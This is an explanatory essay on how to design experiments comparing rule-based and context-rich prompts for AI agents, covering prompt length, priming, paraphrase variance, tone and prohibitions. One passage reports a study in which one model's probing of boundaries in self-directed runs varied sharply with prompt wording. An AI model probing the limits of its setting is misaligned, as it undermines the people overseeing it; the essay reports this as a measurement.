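Language models have trouble with long inputs. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews earlier work, which measures length in tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads. Only half of the 17 models in the RULER benchmark performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens, though all supposedly handled at least that many. In NoLiMa, where the question shares no wording with the passage that answers it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

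A model given a long prompt can fail because it doesn't find the relevant passage, or because it finds the passage but doesn't use it properly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split ordinary problems in maths, general knowledge and coding into evidence and a question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, recited them perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems at 30,000 tokens, as well as it did with short inputs. Its accuracy in answering the same problems still fell by 24.2 percentage points.

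Essays might distract a model, so the researchers also tried blank space. With 30,000 tokens of it, Llama lost 48 points on a task that only required adding three numbers from a list of 50. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which left only the greater distance between evidence and question, and Llama lost 50 points. When they moved the evidence next to the question and put the blank space before both, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral 7B up to 17.

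Larger commercial models were mostly less affected. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task at any length. On maths problems at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. The Claude model lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions but only 6 on maths, which is hard to explain by length alone. Its results for addition and coding are identical at every length, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.

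The smallest amount of filler in these experiments was 3,750 tokens, so they give little reason to worry about the 20 extra words in the refund shop's context prompt. Real prompts can be much longer. Instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from working agent applications, average 1,723 words. The paper reports that models rarely follow overly long instructions perfectly, but the benchmark did not vary length while keeping everything else the same.

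Newer models also recall more of their input. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash parts of an invented encyclopedia and asked about facts in it. Recall stayed near perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply. Such a model is therefore unlikely to fail to recall a rule in a prompt of ordinary length. It may still fail to apply the rule, because in the experiments by Du and colleagues, problem-solving got worse long before recall did as inputs grew.

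### Dilution by other instructions

Adding instructions differs from adding irrelevant text because the agent is supposed to follow every instruction. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules that a script could check, such as word limits and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that satisfied all of them, regardless of how the rules were formatted.

Much of this apparently extreme dilution comes from the way of scoring. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and N = 80, this is about 1.7%, even though the extra rules have not made any single rule harder to follow. The effect also appears with only a few rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions as 81% for a required character count, 73% for a sentence count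 and 87% for a paragraph count. By the same arithmetic, it would satisfy all three together only about 51% of the time, even without dilution.

Dilution would appear as a lower success rate on each rule as the number of rules grows. Kutomanov tested this by giving GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, so every occurrence of a word was a separate trial with one correct outcome. After 642,430 trials, he estimated that the model could follow about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. In IFScale, an earlier benchmark in his review, 20 models had to include a list of words in a business report. The best models included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

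Some of the decline comes from conflicts between instructions. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension between instructions was an important reason performance fell as they added more. A refund agent told both to "resolve complaints in a single reply" and to "ask a supervisor about refunds above $200" faces a conflict however short its prompt is. Before attributing a failure to length, the experimenter should check whether any added instructions conflict with the one under test.

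Dilution can also affect the grading. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a scenario violated any of 57 rules from OpenAI's model spec, a document on how its models should behave. The judges reported violations of a rule less often when they saw all 57 rules than when they saw that rule alone. If a model grades each run against the prompt used in that arm, it may miss more violations in the arm with more rules. Grading one rule at a time, with the same text for both arms, avoids this.

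### The mere presence of rules

The evidence that any text at all can help comes mainly from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. (The title refers to a separate finding about prohibitions and positive instructions.) They tested Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which the agent must write a change that passes the project's tests.

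The researchers first ran the agent three times on every task without any rules and kept the 58 tasks that it solved once or twice. Rules have little room to help or hurt on a task that the agent always or never solves. They then ran each of the 58 tasks once in each of eight conditions, changing only the file of rules that the agent reads at the start.

| Rule file | Tasks solved | Solved only with the rules | Solved only without them | p-value against no rules |
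|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | – |
| Three random files from other projects | 63.8% | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |
| Curated best practices | 63.8% | 14 | 6 | 0.115 |
| Popular files | 60.3% | 18 | 12 | 0.361 |
| Files for the wrong domain | 58.6% | 15 | 10 | 0.424 |
| Files for the right domain | 56.9% | 11 | 7 | 0.481 |
| Popular files with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% | 13 | 9 | 0.523 |
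| Files that needed no format conversion | 56.9% | 15 | 11 | 0.556 |

Random rule files did as well as curated ones, and wrong-domain files, such as rules for web interfaces on a Python task, did slightly better than right-domain files. These results are evidence that the rules didn't help by giving the agent useful information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the presence of a rule file primes the model to work more carefully, almost regardless of the file's content. If so, a context prompt could beat a short rule prompt just because it looks more like a serious briefing.

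The statistics are too weak to establish this. No rule file differs significantly from having no rules, and Cochran's Q test across all eight conditions gives p = 0.697. The researchers cite this result as evidence that the rule files are equivalent, but one of the eight conditions has no rules, so the test also fails to show that rules help.

The main argument for a real benefit is that all seven rule files beat the baseline, which would have a probability of 1 in 128 if each comparison were a fair coin toss. However, all seven comparisons use the same 58 baseline runs, so one unlucky set of runs would make every rule file look good. In the next experiment, the baseline scored 60.3%, above four of the seven rule files.

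The rule files also had plenty of content. Shuffling a file's sentences leaves most of its rules readable, and files from other projects and domains probably share a lot of general advice, such as running the tests before finishing. The results could therefore mean that most rule files contain a few useful rules and that it doesn't much matter where the files come from. Testing for priming requires text with no useful advice, or a single sentence such as "follow best practices". Zhang and colleagues propose the single-sentence test but leave it for future work.

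The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. If the mere presence of rules primes the agent, pass rates should jump as soon as it gets any. Average pass rates stayed between 59% and 67%, with 60.3% for no rules and 66.7% for 50, so any such jump was small. There was no sign of dilution either. But the experiment measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it obeyed the rules, so the agent may have ignored many of the 50 rules without lowering its pass rate.

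### Context files in real projects

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested the context files that software projects use, which mix commands with descriptions. They ran four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files. They attempted every task both without a context file and with a model-written one, and the new tasks also with the developers' own file.

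Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 points on the new tasks. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files outperformed the model-written ones by about 4 points, a significant difference. Model-written files increased costs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

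The extra money went to additional work by agents with context files, which ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. GPT-5.2 used 22% more reasoning tokens on SWE-bench Lite with a model-written file. This looks like the carefulness expected from priming, but it didn't help the agents solve more tasks.

Some of the extra cost of using context files seems to come from what the files instruct agents to do. Removing only the material about testing from the model-written files cut GPT-5.2's cost per task from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench Lite and from $0.47 to $0.37 on the new tasks, with no significant change in success. Agents also used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

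In another test, the researchers deleted all other documentation from the projects before running three of the agents. Model-written files now raised success by 2.7 points on average. This may be because these files normally repeat things the agent can read elsewhere. Priming seems a less natural explanation, because a file should put the agent in a careful mode whether or not the project has other documentation.

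Gloaguen and colleagues also grouped their results by the length of the context file and found no clear relationship between length and success or cost. The developers' files averaged 641 words and ranged from 24 to 2,003. The result is weak evidence against dilution, but it isn't a controlled test of length because the long and short files belong to different projects with different tasks.

These results and the 14-point gain that Zhang and colleagues observed for random rules can both be true. That gain was a net 8 tasks out of 58 tasks chosen because their outcomes were uncertain. If results on the other 442 tasks in the benchmark stayed the same, the gain over all 500 would be 1.6 points, which the experiments with context files could easily miss.

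Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the context reached the agent. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks plus two more. There were three arms, with three runs per task in each:

| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
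| Wiki pages that the agent reads when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The differences are small and not significant, but the experiment could reliably have detected only very large ones. Khatri calculates that an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The wiki arm has its own length confound. For one project, the wiki had the same content as the AGENTS.md file, but for the other two it was about 10 and 18 times as long. Khatri argues that this strengthens the finding of no effect, since agents had more material and still did no better. That would be true if extra material could only help. If it can also dilute the useful content, the harm from the added length may have cancelled out a benefit from reading pages on demand.

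The most informative result comes from a compiler project called opshin, whose file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt with no context, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the wiki, and it finished about 24% sooner with either. Khatri found this pattern after the fact and on only a few tasks, so it may not be reliable. Still, this context led the agent to run fewer tests, whereas the files in the study by Gloaguen and colleagues led agents to run more. Agents following the particular instructions they received would explain both results, but a general increase in carefulness would not.

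### Controls for length and presence

An experimenter can separate these effects by starting with a rule prompt that already has all the facts in the context prompt, then adding different kinds of text to it. In the refund shop example, a filler control would add blank space or an unrelated passage. Another version would add irrelevant but plausible instructions, such as "Use blue paper for gifts" and "Post parcels before noon." A third would add a one-sentence prime, such as "Read each request carefully before you act." "Use good judgment" would be a poor prime because it also suggests that the agent may depart from the rules.

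The context prompt can also be shortened to 16 words: "Refunds end after 30 days, when supplier credit expires. Supervisors check those above $200 for fraud." Each arm answers a different question. The rates in this table, for handling late parcels acceptably, are invented:

| Arm | Question | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with all the facts | What do the same facts achieve as rules? | 65% |
| Same rules plus blank space | Does the amount of text matter? | 62% |
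| Same rules plus irrelevant instructions | Does having more instructions matter, whatever they are? | 68% |
| Same rules plus a one-sentence prime | Would a reminder to be careful do as well? | 70% |
| Full context prompt | Does an explanation do better than rules? | 75% |
| Shortened context prompt | Does the explanation need its extra words? | 74% |

Here, the context prompt leads the rules by 10 points. Adding blank space lowers the rule agents' score by 3 points, so the context prompt probably isn't benefiting from its extra length. Adding irrelevant instructions raises their score by 3 points, 6 more than blank space of the same length, so text that looks like instructions has some effect of its own. The prime produces half of the 10-point gain, and the owner could easily add it to the rules. The context prompt still beats every version of the rules and keeps nearly all of its lead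 when shortened, so neither length nor mere presence can explain the whole difference.

Using only one kind of filler can hide effects that cancel out. If irrelevant instructions lowered the score by 5 points by diluting the rules, but raised it by 5 points by making the agent more careful, that arm would score the same as the plain rules. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that extra text has no effect. Blank space should do much less to make the agent careful, so comparing the two fillers helps to reveal these effects.

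The drawback of shortening is that it tends to remove information. The 16-word version no longer states that the shop bears the whole loss after the credit expires, although a reader might infer this. If the shortened prompt did much worse, the experimenter would not know whether the shorter length or the missing fact was responsible. Equal performance would be easier to interpret.

Experimenters can also test whether dilution caused a particular failure. Du and colleagues had a model recite the relevant material from a long input, then solve the problem from that recitation alone. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, Mistral's accuracy on maths problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Without the essays, it rose only from 70.6% to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from undoing the effect of length. A refund agent could likewise quote every instruction relevant to a case, and a fresh copy of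 the model could then decide the case from those quotations alone. If this helps the long-prompt arm much more than the short-prompt arm, dilution is a likely cause.

### The dispute over padding

Padding the shorter prompt makes the two arms equal in length, but it may make them less comparable in other ways. In Ye's experiment, the prompt for the emptied data contract had 1,984 characters and the one for the full contract had 2,475. Ye left the shorter prompt unpadded, arguing that text which reads like content but carries none would be "a different treatment, not a cleaner control".

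Padding a prompt to match the length of another can itself change how an agent performs. Agents with the emptied contract already spent many tool calls looking for definitions that weren't there, and realistic padding could lead to more of these searches. Even meaningless fillers differ in their effects. In experiments by Du and colleagues, Llama lost 19.4 points on coding tasks with 30,000 tokens of blank space and 50 points with the same number of masked tokens. Repeating the prompt's rules as padding can also affect results. In MMMT-IF, a benchmark of long conversations described by Kutomanov, repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22.3 points.

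Ye's argument works well for the comparison between the emptied and full contracts, where the prompts differed by only 491 characters and accuracy differed by at least 26 points. It works less well for the arm given the whole manual, because that prompt was almost ten times as long as the full-contract prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 did hardly better with the manual than with the bare database, and Ye concedes that the amount of text could be the reason.

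Padding could help to show whether length explains the manual arm's poor result. A further arm could have the full contract, its tools and about 21,700 characters of unrelated text, making its prompt as long as the manual arm's. If accuracy fell to the manual arm's level, the added length would be enough to explain the manual's poor result. If accuracy did not fall, length alone would be an unlikely explanation. Padding would be a different treatment, but it is needed to test the effect of length.

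Whether to pad the shorter prompt depends on which effect the experiment is meant to estimate. To estimate the effect of switching from one prompt to the other, the experimenter should leave both at their natural length. To estimate the effect of form alone, it is best to edit both prompts until their lengths match, and to run padded versions as additional arms alongside the originals.

If the lengths won't match, the experimenter can write each prompt at several lengths, plot the agent's score against the number of tokens, and compare the two forms wherever their lengths overlap. The experimenter should count tokens with the tested model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because passages with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

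This comparison should adjust only for the tokens the experimenter supplies. If an explanation leads the refund agent to look up the delivery date, the extra tool call and its result are part of the explanation's effect, so adjusting for them would remove some of the effect being measured. The experimenter should report total tokens and cost per case as separate outcomes, because a shop owner might well reject a context prompt that handles 2% more cases acceptably but costs 20% more to run.

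## When the wording differs as well as the kind of prompt

Even after an experimenter has matched the facts and the length, the two prompts still use different words, so part of any gap between the arms may be luck. The shop's rule prompt could be worded in thousands of ways, and agents will do better with some wordings than with others for reasons unrelated to rules. Tone and layout also tend to differ systematically between the two kinds of prompt. People often write rules as bulleted commands and prohibitions, with a few words in capitals, and explanations as calm prose. If capitals or bullet points affect an agent, their effect will look like an effect of rules.

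### One wording per arm

Suppose five people each write a rule prompt for the refund shop and five others each write a context prompt, all from the same facts, and the experimenter runs every prompt 1,000 times. In this invented example, agents handle late parcels acceptably in 58%, 62%, 65%, 70% and 75% of runs with the rule prompts, and in 66%, 69%, 72%, 78% and 80% with the context prompts. The context prompts score 7 points higher on average. But an experimenter with only one prompt of each kind could have found a difference between 22 points in favor of context and 9 points in favor of rules, and the rule prompt would have scored higher in 5 of the 25 possible pairings.

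Running the same two prompts more often doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how those two texts perform. Even with all ten prompts, the analysis can mislead if it pools the 10,000 runs and ignores wording. The 7-point gap then has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.9 points and looks certain. Treating the five prompts in each arm as a sample of the prompts people might have written raises the standard error to about 4 points, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance.

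*Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates this mistake with a thought experiment from the psychology of language, which Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests people on a task that uses them, and finds a statistically significant difference between nouns and verbs. A second experimenter picks other nouns and verbs and finds a significant difference in the opposite direction. Both tested enough people to rule out luck in the choice of people, but they didn't account for luck in the choice of words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy because the experimenters treated their words as the only ones of interest (a fixed effect) when they were a sample from a larger population (a random effect).

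Judd, Westfall and Kenny made a similar point in 2012 about the materials that psychologists show to participants. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies it to language models, and warns that an analysis that omits one source of variation will attribute that variation to another. In a prompt experiment, extra runs are like extra participants, and extra wordings are like extra nouns and verbs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore treats both test items and prompt wordings as random draws. It treats the model as fixed because researchers usually choose a model deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models.

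A shop owner choosing between two finished prompts can ignore most of this. But the claim that context prompts work better than rule prompts extends to prompts nobody has tested, so anyone making it needs to test a sample of each kind.

### How much rewording changes

Concern about wording began with older models. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that small formatting changes could alter a model's output, and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found significant differences in accuracy between versions of the same prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which relabelling multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open-weight models. But it argues that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from rigid scoring.

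Researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. Older scoring methods compare the probabilities a model assigns to each option, or search its answer for a fixed pattern, so they can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. With such scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across templates, compared with half a point when a second model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. On maths problems, where the scoring script already recognised equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little across templates whether the script or the second model did the scoring.

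Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict changed at least once for 27% of questions, and for 48% in a set of especially hard science questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual answers change. The refund experiment is mainly about late parcels, so it may have few other cases to average over.

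The objection has less force for agents judged on their actions. If the score depends on whether the agent paid the refund, a script can check the payment record, regardless of how the agent phrased its reply. Rigid text matching elsewhere in the experiment can still affect the result. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested software that tracks which steps of a task remain and blocks the agent from doing the wrong one. Rotating three phrasings of each step over 64 episodes changed success rates little, from 33% to 30% without the software and from 97% to 98% with it. But when a second model rewrote the requests more freely, the software's text matcher misread some of them and reported to the agent that a step it still had to do was finished or blocked. The agent followed these reports and failed the task, although it had interpreted the same request correctly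 without the software.

Other changes in behaviour seem to be real. *Read and Ignore* (2026) left agents largely to direct themselves in simulated public-service settings. Its 80-run pilot tested two models on two rewordings each of a prompt that gave the agent freedom and a prompt that gave it no goal. The agents still mostly explored, wrote files and used all their turns, but one model's probing of boundaries fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1. Someone who tried only one wording could have reported that this model habitually probes boundaries, or that it almost never does. This is worrying for experiments on unanticipated cases, because it suggests that an agent's common behaviours can survive rewording while an unusual one disappears.

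*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) reports smaller effects of paraphrasing for agents that imitate participants in psychology experiments. Paraphrasing changed their scores by at most 8.8 points, while changing the agent's design changed them by more than 32. The paper treats 8.8 points as negligible, which is fair when comparing agent designs but would not be for a 10-point gap between rule-based and context-rich prompts.

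The choice of measure also affects how large the problem looks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define prompt robustness as an agent's accuracy with paraphrased prompts divided by its accuracy with the originals, capped at 1. The cap suits engineers who worry about agents failing when customers phrase things differently. But if a rewording raised the rule agents' accuracy from 60% to 75%, their robustness score would be 1, even though the change could reverse the comparison with the context agents.

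Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how the influence of particular combinations of words changed when the template changed slightly. Influence changed less in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when the prompt included worked examples. But even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the influential combinations changed substantially.

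Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation. Let Δh be the difference between a model's internal representations of two prompts with the same meaning, and p the probability the model gives to a particular next token. To a first approximation:

|change in log p| ≤ ‖gradient of log p‖ × ‖Δh‖

In Llama 3.2 3B, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart as the model processed them, with ‖Δh‖ growing from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The bound is therefore too high to guarantee similar outputs, though a high bound doesn't mean the outputs will differ. Liu and Chu found stronger evidence when they set Δh to zero at a chosen layer, which reduced sensitivity. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these results may help explain the effect but can't show how large it is in the models companies now use for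 agents.

Most of this research concerns single answers. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent can carry a misreading of an instruction into later actions. For example, a refund agent that takes "after 30 days" to mean 30 days from purchase may never look up the delivery date. Tests on single answers may therefore underestimate how sensitive agents are to wording, although agents can also recover from a misreading when a tool returns an unexpected result.

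### Crossing tone and layout with the kind of prompt

Using many wordings deals with chance, but not with tone and layout. If all five rule prompts shout in bullet points and all five context prompts are calm prose, their averages will include the effect of shouting. The experimenter has to write each kind of prompt in each style. For the refund shop, the usual rule prompt might look like this:

> - Do NOT give refunds after 30 days! Supplier credit has EXPIRED by then, and the SHOP bears the loss.
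> - Send refunds above $200 to a SUPERVISOR for a fraud check!

The same rules in calm prose:

> Do not give refunds after 30 days. Supplier credit has expired by then, and the shop bears the loss. Send refunds above $200 to a supervisor for a fraud check.

The usual context prompt:

> Refunds end after 30 days because supplier credit has expired by then and the shop bears the loss. Supervisors see refunds above $200 to check for fraud.

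The same context in emphatic bullets:

> - Refunds end after 30 days because supplier credit has EXPIRED by then, and the SHOP bears the loss!
> - Supervisors see refunds above $200 so that they can check for FRAUD!

Suppose agents handle late parcels acceptably in 58% of runs with the emphatic rules, 68% with the calm rules, 66% with the emphatic context and 74% with the calm context. The usual experiment would compare emphatic rules with calm context and show a 16-point advantage for context. With the style held constant, the advantage is only 6 points in calm prose and 8 in emphatic bullets. The kind of prompt therefore accounts for about 7 of the 16 points and the style for about 9. Separating the effect of the capitals from that of the bullet points would take eight versions of the prompt instead of four.

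The emphatic versions do not use the word "never" because it would add a claim that the shop allows no exceptions. Emphasis alone can also add information. An agent might reasonably read "Do NOT" as a sign that the owner has had trouble with people bending the rule. Stating the agent's authority in all four prompts would limit such inferences.

Grammatical mood can also vary independently of the kind of prompt. "Refunds are unavailable after 30 days" states a rule without a command, and "Bear in mind that supplier credit expires after 30 days" gives context in the imperative. Both sound a little unnatural, but they can show whether agents respond to the imperative form itself.

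Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, comes close to testing this. He translated Claude Code's system prompt from English into Mandarin, French and Spanish and measured how well four models followed its instructions. He then rewrote one instruction, about which tools the agent may use when saving code changes, as a list of facts such as "Disabled: TodoWrite, Task tools". This reduced the variance between languages in how well models followed it by 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from never following it in Mandarin to always following it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did not follow any version in any language.

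Mason attributes the drop in variance to the change from commands to statements, but the new version was also a bulleted list with explicit labels. Another rewrite, which put the same content in a compact bracketed block, reduced the variance by only 38%, which was not significant, so layout may also have mattered. The main result's p-value of 0.045 comes from comparing the rewritten instruction with 21 unchanged ones, and the lowest value that comparison could have produced is 1 in 22. The experiment therefore gives some reason to suspect that grammatical mood matters, but it provides little evidence about whether English-speaking shop owners should avoid commands, because Haiku already followed the original command perfectly in English.

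Other experiments have found moderate effects of tone and layout. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 3% more accurate with neutral prompts than with rude ones, and that the effect varied between models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, for questions about images, changing the option labels from lowercase to uppercase raised accuracy by 6 points, and putting them in double brackets lowered it by 6. An agent's task differs greatly from a multiple-choice question, but these changes to layout alone had effects as large as the 6-point effect of the kind of prompt in the calm refund prompts.

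An experimenter could vary tone systematically by starting from the design in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026). It puts the same instruction into five wrappers, including a bare one, one that claims authority and one that appeals to safety, and pairs each of five versions of the system's instruction with each of five versions of the user's. However, the wrappers change content as well as tone. One warns that violations "will be flagged for review", which tells the model about a consequence.

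### The "do" and "do not" ablation

Prohibitions are another feature that goes with rule prompts, and the best-known evidence about them comes from Zhang and colleagues. They gave their coding agent 18 rules and 35 tasks, of which it solved 65.7%. They then removed one rule at a time and measured the change. Seven rules had an effect of more than 5 percentage points. The three that helped were all prohibitions, and the four that hurt were all positive directives. The table shows these seven and three others that bear on the interpretation:

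| Rule | Phrasing | Effect of having the rule | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code or add unneeded features | Prohibition | +20.0 points | 0.016 |
| Do not install new dependencies | Prohibition | +8.6 | 0.508 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | Prohibition | +5.7 | 0.688 |
| Make minimal, targeted changes | Directive | +2.9 | 1.0 |
| Do not add type stubs or documentation | Prohibition | −2.9 | 1.0 |
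| Do not change the build or test configuration | Prohibition | −2.9 | 1.0 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | Directive | −8.6 | 0.508 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | Directive | −11.4 | 0.289 |
| Read existing test files | Directive | −14.3 | 0.227 |
| Follow the existing code style | Directive | −14.3 | 0.180 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should tell agents what not to do, but the rules they compare differ in content as well as phrasing. All three helpful prohibitions keep the agent's changes small, while the four harmful directives give it something more to do or consider. A patch scores well on the benchmark if it fixes one bug and breaks nothing else, so advice to do less may help whether it is phrased as a prohibition or a directive.

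The instruction to "make minimal, targeted changes" and the ban on unrelated refactoring mean much the same thing, so they allow the closest comparison of positive and negative wording. The agent solved seven fewer tasks when the ban was removed, even though the positive version was still in the prompt, and only one fewer when the positive version was removed. This is some evidence that prohibitions work better, but the ban is also more specific, since it names refactoring and unneeded features. A proper test would reverse each rule's phrasing while keeping its content, for example "Refactor only the code that the issue concerns" and "Do not leave relevant edge cases unhandled."

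The pattern also depends on which rules count as having an effect. With a threshold of 3 or 5 points, all three helpful rules are prohibitions and all four harmful rules are directives (p = 0.029). At 7 points, one prohibition drops out and p rises to 0.067. At 10 points, only one prohibition and three directives remain, and p is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.13 for a test that uses all 18 rules without a threshold. The pattern also does not hold if the threshold is low enough to count a change of one task, which is worth 2.9 points. Three of the six helpful rules are then directives, and two of the seven harmful rules are prohibitions.

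Their other experiments don't clearly favour prohibitions either. When they gave the agent one rule at a time on 17 tasks that it normally solves, the ban on new dependencies was among the three most damaging rules, with four failures compared with about two expected without any rule. On 58 tasks, the agent succeeded 60.3% of the time with ten constraint-based safety rules and 63.8% of the time with ten rules about process, but this difference was not significant. *Semantic Gravity Wells: Why Negative Constraints Backfire* (2026) argues against prohibitions, but it used a model with 7 billion parameters and prompts that call for a single word, so it may have little bearing on a coding agent.

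It would also help to know what the agent does without the rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of 642 rules for coding agents, labels each rule by topic, logical form, and whether it goes with or against what the agent does without it. A ban on something the agent never does should have no effect, which might be why the ban on changing the build configuration made so little difference. Experimenters could use such labels to compare prohibitions and directives on the same topic that require equally large changes in behaviour.

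If prohibitions do help agents, rule prompts have an advantage unrelated to leaving out reasons, because context prompts usually contain fewer prohibitions. The shop owner could include both a prohibition and its reason by writing "We don't refund after 30 days, because supplier credit expires then."

### The wording of the grader's prompt

Some outcomes need a model as the grader, such as whether a refund agent explained a refusal considerately. The wording of the grader's own prompt can change the scores. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of each grading prompt, on tasks from 12 datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With a single wording repeated five times, the models' scores had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, the average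 was 0.40 in their table, though their text gives 0.24. People who graded with the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

Agreement was higher for checking whether an answer was correct (0.47) or supported by evidence (0.69) than for judging the quality of conversation (0.26 to 0.39). This partly reconciles the result with Hua and colleagues' finding that model judges are stable, since their judges only compared an answer with a known correct one. But even on a correctness task, rewording the grader's prompt changed the ranking of the four evaluated models in 43.3% of comparisons.

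Some of the disagreement may come from differences in meaning. One wording used "understandable" as the criterion for a response, and another used "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Human readers rated the prompts' equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

When both arms have the same grading prompt, harsh wording biases the comparison only if it affects one arm more than the other. For example, asking whether the agent "justified its decision" could favour context agents, because they have reasons to repeat, while asking whether it "applied the policy correctly" could favour rule agents.

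The best control is to score the agent's actions from the records wherever possible. For everything else, the experimenter can have several people each write a version of the grading prompt without seeing either arm's instructions, grade every run with every version, and report how much the gap between arms varies from version to version. In the experiments by Subasic and colleagues, averaging over five wordings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to 0.54–0.55. They acknowledge that some of this improvement may come simply from grading each item several times.

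### Writing a paraphrase set

A paraphrase set is a group of prompts that express the same content in different words, and the experimenter runs all of them. The writers should not know the hypothesis or the test cases. An experimenter who writes every version alone will probably take more care over the ones they expect to win. For the refund shop, each writer could receive the list of facts and write both a rule prompt and a context prompt. Comparing each writer's two prompts then removes some of the variation in how well people write.

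Language models can write paraphrases too, but it's better to use several models and exclude the one under test. A single model may phrase every version in similar ways, so the set would represent that model's prompts more than the ones shop owners write. Hua et al. and Subasic et al. each used only one model for their rewordings.

Someone must then check that the content is equal. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sampled about 50 pairs of original and altered texts of each type and had GPT-5.4 rate how well the meaning survived, on a scale where 5 means identical intent and information and 3 means that some constraint has become ambiguous. Paraphrases of users' requests averaged 5.00, and paraphrases of tool parameter descriptions averaged 4.72. No pair scored 2 or lower. But high ratings don't guarantee that agents will treat two prompts alike. Subasic and colleagues found almost no relationship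 between how similar two grading prompts were in meaning and how well the resulting scores agreed. A stricter check would be to give every wording the quiz on facts and background beliefs used for the information-matched condition. Experimenters should reject unsuitable wordings before the first run, because afterwards they could keep the ones that gave the result they wanted.

Every wording should then be run on every test case, so that the analysis can distinguish a difficult case from a poor wording. It can do this using a statistical model with crossed random effects, which estimates how much results vary between wordings and between cases at the same time. *DEPART* (2026) notes that such models are standard in psycholinguistics and that others have recommended them for evaluating language models.

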